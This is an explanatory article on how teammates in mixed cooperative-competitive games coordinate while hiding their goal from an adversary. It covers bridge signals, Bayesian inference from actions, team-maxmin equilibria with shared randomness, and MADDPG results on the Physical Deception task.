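# Coordinating with teammates while concealing intent from adversaries in mixed cooperative-competitive teams

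## What a team gives away when it coordinates in view of an opponent

In a mixed cooperative-competitive team, agents, which may be people, robots or computer programs, pursue a shared goal while an opponent pursues a contrary one. Much of the research on these teams comes from robot motion planning and from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. In both fields, teammates who cannot talk freely must infer each other's intentions from their actions, which the opponent can often see too.

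In bridge, two defenders signal to each other in view of the declarer, whom they are trying to stop from winning a promised number of tricks. They may not discuss their cards, but they may agree beforehand that certain plays carry a meaning. Sports Illustrated's *A good code can be cracked* (1959) describes a hand in which one defender, East, was about to lead a diamond for his partner, West, to trump. East wanted West to lead a club next. They had agreed that a high diamond meant West should lead a spade and a low one meant he should lead a club, so East led the nine, the lower of his two remaining diamonds. The declarer, who knew the code, played the ten of diamonds and kept back the three. West didn't see the three, assumed East had it, and read the nine as the higher of East's two diamonds. He led a spade, and the declarer won the tricks he had promised.

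The law of bridge, as reproduced by the Polish bridge union (PZBS) in *Partnership Understandings*, requires each partnership to make its agreements available to its opponents. Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge* that partner and opponents can both decode a bid, so a player who wants to deceive the opponents must be willing to deceive partner as well. To hide information from the opponents without deceiving each other, partners need a secret that only they share. Winkler, in *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, showed that they can sometimes use cards that they can deduce and the opponent cannot.

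The same condition applies outside card games. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) note that an actor can be clearer to a friend than to an adversary only if the two observers sense different things. In their example, a truck must deliver two of four packages, two of which start at factory A and two at factory B. The friend can look up which factory a package came from, while the adversary sees only that packages go aboard. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend can identify the pair, while the adversary still has six possible pairs to consider. Loading one from each factory would leave the friend with four. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the friend's count from the adversary's and dividing by the largest possible difference, so the first plan scores (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1. Without the friend's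 extra knowledge, the two counts would always be equal and every plan would score zero.

### The setting in words and symbols

In this setting, a team is a set of agents that share one reward but act separately, each on its own observations. The adversary is an agent whose reward falls when the team's rises, and it watches the team to infer what the team knows. The team's private information is what it knows and the adversary does not, such as which of several landmarks is the target. Each agent sees only part of the world (partial observability) and chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given the agent's observations.

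The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. As Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, set it out, a game for n agents has these parts:

- a set of states S, and a distribution ρ over starting states;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ;
- a transition function T: S × A₁ × … × Aₙ → S, so that the next state depends on what everyone does;
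- for each agent a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) and a reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and the agent's action.

Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢᵗ, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Agents 1 to n − 1 form a team with identical rewards, and agent n is an adversary whose reward conflicts with theirs. The private information g is a feature of the state that at least one team member observes and agent n does not. After watching the history hₜ up to time t, the adversary assigns each possible g a posterior probability P(g | hₜ). A team conceals g when it keeps this posterior close to the adversary's belief before play began, and deceives when the posterior comes to favour a wrong value. The game doesn't directly reward either one, so leaking information about g lowers the team's return only through how the adversary uses it.

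Learning good policies in such a game is hard even without the need for secrecy. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Rewards also depend on everyone's choices, which makes each agent's contribution hard to isolate. Lowe and colleagues give a simple coordination problem in which the chance that a single sampled update points in the right direction halves with every added agent. Their remedy is centralized training, in which each agent has a critic, a learned evaluator that uses all the agents' observations and actions to estimate how well that agent will do. Because the critic receives every agent's action, changes in their policies no longer make the environment look unstable. After training, the agents act without the critics, each using only its own observations. Since every agent has its own critic, the method works for opponents as well as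 teammates. However, it does not give teammates a private channel, so during play they must again rely on watching each other.

### How much two agents tell an observer

Suppose there are two landmarks, left and right, each equally likely to be the target. An agent that knows the target moves toward it with probability 0.9 and toward the other landmark with probability 0.1. The adversary knows these figures and sees the agent go left. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how probable it made the observed move:

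P(target is left | one move left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now a second agent, which also knows the target and makes its own choice independently with the same probabilities, goes left as well. The probabilities multiply, the equal priors cancel, and the posterior becomes

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988

Each matching move multiplies the adversary's odds by nine, so they are 9 to 1 after one agent, 81 to 1 after two, and 729 to 1 after three. Teammates who act alike on the same information give the adversary extra evidence.

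Watching a second independent agent helps the adversary judge when to trust its guess, but does not make the guess more accurate overall. The two agents disagree 18% of the time, and their moves then cancel out, leaving the adversary back at 0.5. Counting those cases, an adversary that must name a landmark is right 90% of the time (0.81 plus half of 0.18), the same as with one agent. Knowing when to trust the guess still helps a good deal if the adversary can wait before committing itself. A third agent also raises overall accuracy, to about 97%.

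Matching moves reveal more than a single move when each agent consults the target separately. If the second agent copies the first without consulting the target, the two moves give the opponent no more evidence than one, and the posterior stays at 0.9. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) models a similar leak, in which an adversary questions several agents in turn. Each answer reveals a fragment of the secret, and no agent can see how much the adversary already has. The adversary learns the secret once it has enough fragments to work it out.

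Suppose instead that the agents always split, one to each landmark, and that which agent goes where doesn't depend on the target. The adversary would see the same split whichever landmark was the target, so its posterior would stay at 0.5. But if the first agent always took the target and the second the decoy, an adversary that could tell the agents apart would identify the target at once. A fixed rule, such as sending the first agent left and the second right, is enough to prevent this here, though in games where an opponent can exploit a fixed rule, the team may need a shared random choice.

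Splitting up works when one agent at the target is enough, as in Physical Deception, where two agents hide which landmark is the target, but it would fail if the task needed both agents there. It also hides the target from every observer, including any teammate who has not learned it some other way.

### Unpredictable, ambiguous, misleading

Hiding one's intentions differs from being unpredictable, though people often treat the two as the same. Unpredictability is about how hard the next action is to guess, while hiding a goal depends on how little the action reveals about it. In the example above, the lone agent is somewhat random, with one move in ten going the wrong way, but the adversary's confidence in its goal still rises to 0.9. The pair that splits by a fixed rule is perfectly predictable and reveals nothing about its goal.

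Robot motion planners have a precise version of this. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, use an observer that has seen a robot travel from its start S to a point Q and assigns each candidate goal G a probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)]) × P(G)

where C is the cost of the path travelled and C\* the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The bracket is the size of the detour: how much further the robot will have gone, if G is its goal, than it needed to. The most predictable path to a goal is the straight one. The most legible path, meaning the one that lets an observer name the goal soonest, bends away from the other goals. Nobody would have forecast the bend, but once it appears only one goal explains it. So a movement can be surprising and, for that very reason, informative.

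Ambiguity also differs from false belief. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) traces the distinction to the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who held that one deceives either by "hiding the true" or by "showing the false". Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, defined each as a condition on the observer's posterior. Hiding requires that the real goal look no more likely than some other goal, and its effectiveness is measured by the entropy of the observer's beliefs, which peaks when all the goals look equally likely. Showing the false requires that some wrong goal look strictly more likely than the real one, and is measured by the gap between their probabilities. Under pure ambiguity, an observer that considers k goals equally likely still has a one-in-k chance of guessing the real one.

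*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) measures concealment and deception on one scale. The agent's score is 1 plus the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, minus the probability it assigns to the most likely wrong goal. With two goals, the score is 2 when the observer is certain of the true goal, 1 when it considers both equally likely, and 0 when it is certain of the wrong one. An agent that minimises this score will therefore go beyond hiding its goal and mislead the observer whenever it can.

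Deception is riskier than ambiguity because it depends on the observer having a wrong model of the agent. Suppose the informed agent in the landmark example bluffs by moving toward the decoy with probability 0.9. After a typical move, an adversary unaware of the bluff will assign the true target a probability of only 0.1, but one that has worked out the bluff will assign it 0.9. If the observer knows the agent's policy, no policy can push this probability below 0.5 on average in this example. Ambiguity doesn't depend on the observer being mistaken. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the agent's actions carry zero information about its goal, no observer can beat chance from those actions. This difference matters most when the two sides meet repeatedly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against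 Learnable Observer* (2026) finds that earlier work on deceptive paths had considered only single encounters, in which the observer has no chance to learn the deception.

### Three readings of one action

An agent working alone can judge an action solely by its effect on the task. A bridge player has more to consider because, according to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), a bid informs others about the bidder's cards, limits what everyone may bid afterwards, and may become the contract. A team member in view of an adversary has to consider an action's effect on the task and what both a teammate and the adversary will conclude from it. The best action in one of these respects may be poor in another.

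Yammanuru and colleagues measured the conflict between informing a friend and concealing intent from a foe, using a single simulated robot with fixed observers. They score legibility as the average probability an observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting most. In one layout, the friend's and the foe's fields of view overlapped only in part. A straight path scored 0.438 with both, while a planned path raised the friend's score to 0.540 and avoided the foe's view entirely. In another layout, the foe's field of view lay wholly inside the friend's, and the planner gave the foe four times the friend's weight. A feint toward a decoy lowered the foe's score from 0.431 to 0.368, but it also lowered the friend's from 0.442 to 0.369. These are a few hand-made scenes, but they fit the point Kulkarni and colleagues made about sensors. The robot could serve both aims when the observers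 saw different things, but when they saw the same thing, hiding its goal from the foe reduced the friend's score by about as much as the foe's.

To predict either reading, an agent needs some theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes, knows or wants. In *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a blue team reasons from the perspective of a red team that is testing hypotheses about blue's intentions, and chooses its actions accordingly. Blue relies on its own model of red, and the real red team may know more or less than that model assumes. A team that cannot communicate may also learn about its own situation from how the opponent reacts, as Falco (2026) shows in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*.

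Teammates need the same skill to read each other. According to Sports Illustrated, West had enough evidence to catch the declarer's trick. The declarer's bidding made sense only if he held the ace of spades, so East could not have been asking for a spade. West interpreted East's card as a signal but forgot that the declarer had a reason to make it misleading.

When agents are learning, their models of one another go out of date. How a teammate interprets an action depends on the teammate's policy, which changes in response to the agent's own, while the adversary adapts to both. Lowe and colleagues let agents estimate one another's policies from observed behaviour, which helps with prediction, but they warn that agents in competitive settings can overfit to the opponents they train with and fail when those opponents change. A team may therefore learn a manoeuvre that confuses the adversary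 it trained against but is obvious to a different one.

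## A matching game solved by hand: what shared randomness is worth to a team

A fixed rule was enough to hide the target in the landmark example, but in many games an opponent that can predict the team's moves can block them. The team's members then have to move unpredictably while still coordinating with each other, which is difficult if they can't talk.

The smallest game with this problem has two teammates, Ann and Ben, and one opponent. Ann and Ben each choose left or right without communicating, while the opponent names a side. The team scores 1 if Ann and Ben choose the same side and the opponent names the other one, and 0 otherwise. The lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) and *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) both solve a version in which the team wins when all three choices match. Swapping the labels on the opponent's two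 moves turns one version into the other, so both have the same value.

### What the team can guarantee

Assume the opponent knows the team's strategy, including its probabilities, but not how any hidden coin will land. Then no fixed plan guarantees Ann and Ben more than 0. If the plan sends them both to the same side, the opponent names that side and they score 0. If it sends them to different sides, they score 0 whatever the opponent does.

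Now let each of them randomise privately. Ann goes left with probability p and Ben with probability q, independently. If the opponent names right, the team scores with probability pq. If the opponent names left, the team scores with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent will choose whichever is worse for the team, leaving it with

min(pq, (1 − p)(1 − q))

The product of the two terms is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two terms cannot both exceed 1/4. At p = q = 1/2 both terms equal 1/4, so 1/4 is the best Ann and Ben can do. They fail to match half the time, and when they do match, the opponent blocks them half the time.

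Next, the teammates get a coin that only they can see. They both go left on heads and right on tails. They always match, and the opponent is wrong half the time, so the team scores 1/2 on average. No strategy guarantees more, because an opponent that names a side at random limits the team to at most 1/2 on average.

If the opponent can see the coin too, following it scores 0. Brice and colleagues argue that no other use of such a coin would help. Any rule the team uses does best after some particular outcome of the coin, and the team would do at least as well by always playing as if that outcome had come up. Ann and Ben then have only private randomness, so the value falls to 1/4.

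The coin therefore adds 1/4 to the team's score if it stays hidden from the opponent. If the opponent sees it with probability e, and the team can't tell when, following the coin scores (1 − e)/2, which still beats private randomness as long as e is below 1/2.

*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that a source of randomness is usually either private to one player or public to everyone. Ann and Ben need a less common kind, which they share but the opponent can't see. Once the opponent has seen where they went, it knows how the coin landed, so they need a fresh flip for every round. With 40 secret flips and 100 rounds, they could use the coin in 40 rounds and private randomness in the other 60, for an expected total of 40 × 1/2 + 60 × 1/4 = 35. The expected total would be 50 with unlimited flips and 25 with none. Two papers study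 this scarcity. In *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (2008), the teammates in a repeated game have a secure channel of limited capacity. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017), the opponent watches the team imperfectly, so the teammates can build new secrets from what it fails to see.

With more than two teammates, it also matters who shares randomness with whom. In the version by Brice and colleagues with three teammates, the team wins 1/8 of the time if they all randomise separately and 1/2 if they all share one source. Now suppose each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 (a "die") that the third teammate can't see. If one pair uses its die and the third player randomises alone, the team wins 1/4 of the time. The team does better if each player says heads when both of her dice are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three say heads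 when all three dice are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say tails when at least two dice are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. These probabilities are equal at α ≈ 0.347, and the team then wins with probability about 0.278 whichever side the opponent picks. Brice and colleagues prove that this is optimal.

### Protecting a message with the same coin

In the matching game, the coin is the only private information Ann and Ben have. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one teammate, here Ann, privately sees a random bit, 0 or 1. She announces a bit in public, and then Ben and the opponent each guess the bit she saw. The team wins only if Ben is right and the opponent is wrong.

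Without a shared coin, the opponent can learn as much from Ann's announcement as Ben can, and the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. With a shared coin, Ann tells the truth on heads and announces the opposite on tails. Ben sees the coin too, so he always recovers the bit. The opponent still assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the bit, and the team wins half the time. Carminati and colleagues score a loss as −1, so they give the two values as −1/2 and 0. A secret key in cryptography is the same kind of shared randomness.

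### Team-maxmin equilibrium, with and without the coin

These are both adversarial team games, in which the adversary's payoff is exactly the opposite of the team's. The solution for teammates who randomise separately comes from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). Write xᵢ for the strategy of teammate i, y for the adversary's strategy and u for the team's payoff, with n players in all. A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) solves

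max over x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ of (min over y of E[u])

where each teammate draws her action from her own xᵢ. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, defined the version for teammates who can draw their plans jointly, the team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device (TMECor). A single distribution μ over combinations of plans replaces the separate ones:

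max over μ of (min over y of E[u])

Farina pictures this as a set of envelopes. Before the game, the teammates meet in secret and write several complete plans, each covering what every member will do in every situation. Just before play, they pick one envelope at random, with agreed probabilities, and everyone follows the plan inside. In the matching game they need two envelopes, "both left" and "both right". This is called preplay coordination, because the teammates exchange nothing afterwards except what their public actions reveal. Farina adds that they needn't meet to pick the envelope, because each could feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator. That fails if the opponent can read the clock and knows the generator, because it can then work out which envelope they picked.

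The TME is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Some are much worse. Suppose Ann and Ben both go left and the opponent names left. If either teammate alone switches to right, they no longer match, so the team still gets 0. They would win if they switched together. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues prove that the ratio between the team's payoff in the TME and its payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinite, even with two teammates and two actions each.

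Under the TME, it also matters which side has to reveal its strategy first, unlike in ordinary two-player zero-sum games. If the opponent had to commit first in the matching game, Ann and Ben could both go to the side it was less likely to name and win at least half the time without a coin. When they commit first, they win only a quarter of the time, because two people randomising separately cannot produce a half-and-half mixture of "both left" and "both right". A shared coin makes such mixtures possible. Farina, Celli and colleagues show in *Ex ante coordination in team games* that TMECor allows exactly the strategies obtained by averaging over independent ones. With the coin, the matching game is worth 1/2 whoever commits first.

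How much a team loses without a shared coin depends on the game. Celli and Gatti extend the matching game to n players, including the adversary, with m actions each. The team's value is m^(1−n) without correlation and 1/m with it, so correlation multiplies the value by m^(n−2). This factor is 2 for Ann and Ben, and 81 for five teammates with three actions each. Basilico and colleagues prove that the factor never exceeds m^(n−2), so matching games are the worst case.

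Private communication during play can help a team even more. Suppose Ann and Ben have a third teammate who sees which side the opponent has named but has no move of her own. Celli and Gatti call such a player a spy. If she can tell Ann and Ben in secret, they win every time. Otherwise they win half the time with a shared coin and a quarter of the time without one. These differences were far smaller in randomly generated games. In three-player games of one size, a team could in theory get over 45 times as much with private communication as with a shared coin alone, but Celli and Gatti found an average ratio below 2. Random payoffs seldom require teammates to match exactly or to pass on a secret, so these averages are a poor guide to games that do.

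### A coordinator that has to forget

Private communication makes a team's best strategy easier to compute as well as more valuable. Celli and Gatti show that a team with a private channel can find its best strategy in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows manageably with the size of the game. With only preplay coordination, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. With no correlation, even approximating the team's value is hard.

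Teammates who can talk freely pool everything they know, so they act as a single player in an ordinary two-player game. A team that can only plan ahead is also like a single player, a coordinator that makes every member's choices but must not use what Ann knows when it chooses for Ben. In the message game, the coordinator knows the bit when it makes Ann's announcement, but must act as if it has forgotten the bit when it makes Ben's guess. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

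A player that forgets nothing can get the same results by drawing a complete plan at the start or by randomising afresh at each decision. Kuhn proved this equivalence in the 1950s, and efficient algorithms for two-player games depend on it. The equivalence fails for a forgetful coordinator. In the matching game, such a coordinator gets 1/2 if it draws a complete plan in advance (TMECor) but 1/4 if it flips a new coin for each teammate (TME).

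The coordinator should therefore choose among complete plans, but even a small game has many. In the smallest game that Carminati and colleagues tested, a three-player poker game with only 151 positions, the team has 24 distinguishable situations with two actions in each. That gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, plans, though many differ only in situations that never arise.

Carminati and colleagues also classify both TME and TMECor as NP-complete against a single adversary. When the adversary is a team, TMECor becomes Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means that a computer could solve it efficiently if it could consult an instant solver for NP problems. TME becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is probably harder still. Problems in that class ask whether some choice succeeds against every reply. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even for a forgetful player with no opponent, so much of the difficulty doesn't come from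 opponents.

A team could settle for any Nash equilibrium instead. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, note that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete, but that one can be approximated efficiently. CLS is a class of search problems thought to be easier than NP-hard ones. But the equilibrium the team finds might be the one in which Ann and Ben are stuck on left.

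### Solving small poker and dice games

Carminati and colleagues remove the forgetting by giving the coordinator less information. If two poker players collude against a third, the coordinator sees the bets but nobody's cards. When Ann, one of the colluding players, has to act, the coordinator issues an instruction for every card she might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise check", and she follows the part that applies to her. If she checks, the coordinator can rule out the king. Since the coordinator has no private cards to forget, the result is an ordinary two-player game, which Carminati and colleagues call the belief game. Nobody has to send instructions during play, because each teammate can work out the coordinator's part from the plan the team drew beforehand. The opponent sees the same bets but doesn't know which plan the team drew, so it can't be sure what a check rules out.

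The drawback is size, because every combination of instructions becomes a separate action. If the original game has depth d and at most b actions per turn, the belief game can have up to b^(2kd+d) nodes, where k, the "information complexity", measures how much the teammates' information differs and equals 1 when they all know the same things. The team belief DAG (a network of one-way links with no loops) is more compact because it merges points that the coordinator reaches by different routes with the same belief. It has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) links, where |H| is the number of positions in the original game.

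To solve the resulting game, Carminati and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays the game repeatedly and shifts each decision toward actions that would have done better. They compared it with column generation, which Celli and Gatti introduced for these games. Column generation keeps a short list of complete plans, finds the best mixture of them, adds the plan that does best against the opponent's reply, and repeats until no new plan helps. Celli and Gatti prove that some optimal mixture uses no more plans than the opponent has sequences of moves, so a short list can be enough.

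The table shows some of the games in which two players team up against a third. The times include set-up and are for the stricter of two accuracy levels.

| Game | Positions | k | Belief game nodes | Links in team's DAG | Time with DAG | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 ranks | 151 | 6 | 2,119 | 918 | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 | 98 s | 0.3 s |
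| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | not completed | not completed | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 1 bet, 3 ranks, 3 suits | 12,688 | 6 | 1,293,658 | 49,005 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 bets, 2 ranks, 3 suits | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178,141,285 | 4,183,685 | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | not completed | 13,749,608 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The number of positions in a game is a poor predictor of how hard the game is for the DAG method. The method solved a Leduc game with 1.3 million positions in under a minute but ran out of memory on a Kuhn game with 33,001, because in the Kuhn game each teammate could be holding any of twelve cards that the other couldn't see. Column generation performed well on the Kuhn games and badly on the large Leduc one. Full-sized poker is much harder than these examples. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of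 two, each player may hold any of 1,326 hands, so k could be as high as 2,652.

### What the values take for granted

Treating the team as one player assumes that its members want exactly the same thing. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) drops this assumption. If Ann earned a bonus for going left, she might go left even when the coin flip called for right.

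The teammates must also have agreed how to use the coin. If Ann learned that heads means left and Ben learned that heads means right, they would never match and would score 0, which is worse than the 1/4 they could get without a shared coin. The definition of TMECor gives two strangers no way to choose between these conventions.

The analysis also assumes that everyone knows the rules of the game and the probabilities of any chance events. Aggarwal and How (2026) argue in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* that strategies built on such probabilities become exploitable when an opponent can change those probabilities, for example by choosing where to hide the flag in a capture-the-flag game.

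The values are guarantees against an opponent that responds as well as possible. Against a weaker opponent, a different strategy may score more than the guaranteed one. If the opponent names left 70% of the time, for example, Ann and Ben can both go right and score 0.7 on average without a coin. But if the opponent notices, it can hold them to 0 by naming right.

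## Physical Deception: two agents hide which landmark is the target

Ann and Ben had to randomise in the matching game because the opponent could block any side it predicted. In Physical Deception, a task Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, a team can be completely predictable and still hide its secret. Two agents and an adversary move around a flat simulated world with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The team wants one of its agents at the target and the adversary far from it, while the adversary wants to reach the target itself. Both agents know which landmark is the target, but the adversary has to infer it from their movements. Larger versions add landmarks and agents in equal numbers but still have only one adversary.

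*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what each side observes in the two-landmark version. Each agent gets the positions of the target, both landmarks, the adversary and its teammate, all relative to itself. The adversary gets the relative positions of both landmarks and both agents, but nothing that marks the target. Nobody can send messages. Lowe and colleagues gave their agents and adversaries no memory, so their adversary couldn't add up evidence over an episode. This made it easier to deceive than the Bayesian observer in the earlier landmark example.

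### Why the team covers every landmark

Mao and colleagues give the rewards at each time step as

r(team) = −min(d₁, d₂) + d₀

r(adversary) = −d₀

where d₁ and d₂ are the two agents' distances from the target and d₀ is the adversary's. Only the nearer agent's distance counts, so the other agent can go anywhere without costing the team anything directly.

Suppose the landmarks are one unit apart. If both agents go to the target and the adversary follows them, every distance is zero and the team scores 0. If both go to the decoy and the adversary follows them there, the team still scores −1 + 1 = 0, even though the bluff succeeds. If one agent goes to each landmark, the nearer agent's distance is 0 and the adversary has to guess. It ends up at the target half the time and one unit away the other half, so the team averages 1/2. An adversary that waits halfway between the landmarks also gives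 the team 1/2.

As in the earlier landmark example, the assignment of agents to landmarks must not depend on which landmark is the target. The agents can ensure this by choosing the assignment that requires less travel. Both can see all the positions, so they can work out the same assignment without talking or using a shared coin flip.

The team needs as many agents as landmarks. If two agents had three landmarks and always covered the target, the adversary could rule out the uncovered landmark.

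Despite the task's name, this strategy is concealment rather than deception, because it leaves the adversary uncertain without giving it a false belief. Unlike in the adversarial team games of the previous section, one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The two rewards add up to −min(d₁, d₂), so both can rise if the team gets closer to the target.

### How MADDPG trains the agents

Lowe and colleagues' method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), adds centralized training to a single-agent algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A DDPG agent has two neural networks, an actor that turns observations into actions and a critic that rates those actions. Training uses past experience stored in a replay buffer. It repeatedly adjusts the critic to fit the rewards the agent received, then adjusts the actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly.

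When several agents use DDPG separately, each critic receives only its own agent's observation and action. In MADDPG, agent i's critic, Qᵢ, also receives everyone else's, and x = (o₁, …, o_N) stands for all the observations together. For each stored step, the training procedure does the following:

1. It computes a target value, y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), from the reward received and the critic's estimate for the next step. The primes on Q and on the actions mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target value from jumping about.
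2. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)².
3. It adjusts the actor μᵢ along the gradient ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ, where the first factor measures how the action changes with the actor's parameters and the second how the critic's estimate changes with that action.

In Physical Deception, the adversary's critic receives the cooperating agents' observations, which include the target's position, but the adversary's actor never receives that position. During training, the critic can therefore use the target's position to evaluate each of the adversary's moves, while the actor learns to make good moves from the visible positions alone.

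Lowe and colleagues found that separately trained DDPG agents struggled. One agent ran straight to the target with the adversary behind it, while the other wandered off. They suggest that older methods fail in such tasks mainly because they lack a consistent training signal. For example, if an agent correctly heads for the decoy while its teammate moves away from the target, the team's reward falls. The agent's critic doesn't receive the teammate's action, so it can't determine which move lowered the reward. Running to the target is easier to learn because it shortens the team's distance to the target whatever the teammate does.

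### The success rates of 2017

Lowe and colleagues tested every pairing of MADDPG and DDPG on the two sides. They counted a side as successful if it came within a small distance of the target. The table gives success rates as percentages of episodes.

| Team | Adversary | Team, 2 landmarks | Adversary, 2 landmarks | Team, 4 landmarks | Adversary, 4 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4 | 39.2 | 81.5 | 28.3 |
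| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 19.8 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9 | 59.0 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7 | 38.6 | 18.4 | 35.8 |

Both sides can succeed in the same episode. With two landmarks and MADDPG on both sides, their success rates add up to 133.6%, so both must have reached the target in at least a third of episodes. Lowe and colleagues define the team's success rate, about 94%, as how often the team reached the target, but they also describe it as how often the team deceived the adversary. The adversary's success rate is a better measure of how well the team hid the target.

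With two landmarks and a MADDPG adversary, switching the team from DDPG to MADDPG raised its success rate at reaching the target from 68.9% to 94.4% and cut the adversary's from 59.0% to 39.2%. With four landmarks, the same switch raised the team's success rate by about 46 percentage points but cut the adversary's by less than 4, so most of the benefit came from getting an agent to the target and little from keeping the adversary away.

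The adversary's training mattered as much as the team's. With two landmarks, a DDPG adversary reached the target 16.4% of the time against a MADDPG team, while a MADDPG adversary reached it 39.2% of the time. Even the higher rate is below the 50% expected from guessing. This could mean that the team misled the adversary, but it could equally mean that the adversary often hovered between the landmarks, which gets the same average reward as guessing but never counts as a success.

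Lowe and colleagues also tried to make policies less dependent on one particular opponent by training an ensemble, a set of alternative policies from which each side drew one at random for each episode. Teammates shared the draw, so the ensemble was a learned version of the envelopes in Farina's account of preplay coordination. In the two-landmark task, a single-policy team hid the target less well from an adversary with an ensemble. That adversary spent an average of 5.55 time steps at the target, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with a single policy. When the team also had an ensemble, the ensemble adversary's average was 4.44.

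### Teaching coverage first

Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, split the task into two stages. They first rewarded the agents for covering the landmarks, one agent to each, and gradually mixed in a deception reward once the agents could do this reliably. The deception reward rose with the adversary's distance from the target. The order mattered because agents trained on the deception reward alone never settled on any reasonable behaviour.

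Their network could also handle a changing number of agents because it compressed the landmarks and opponents each agent saw into a fixed-size summary, and all teammates shared one set of parameters. This allowed a curriculum in which the team grew during training, though they report results for only two and three agents. Unlike Lowe and colleagues' agents, these teammates could exchange messages that the adversary didn't receive.

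In the reported results, the adversary followed a fixed rule rather than learning, and headed for whichever landmark had an agent closest to it. The next table shows how the team's behaviour changed as the weight on the deception reward increased. "Steps covered" is the average number of time steps per episode in which the agents were close to covering all the landmarks, and "target chosen" is the average number of times the adversary selected the target.

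| Deception weight | Steps covered, 2 agents | Target chosen, 2 agents | Steps covered, 3 agents | Target chosen, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At a weight of 0.5, training failed again. Coverage declined at lower weights because the agent assigned to the target learned to stop a little short of it. The agent on the decoy was then closer to its landmark, so the adversary followed its rule and went to the decoy. This is deception in the strict sense, and it relies entirely on the adversary's rule. An adversary that could learn might notice this and head for the landmark whose agent had stopped short.

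These results are also weaker evidence than Lowe and colleagues' about whether agents can discover concealment for themselves. In the original task, covering the decoy raises the agents' reward only because it confuses the adversary. Ghiya and Sycara rewarded coverage directly, so their agents would have learned to spread out even with no adversary present.

### Identical teammates, different roles

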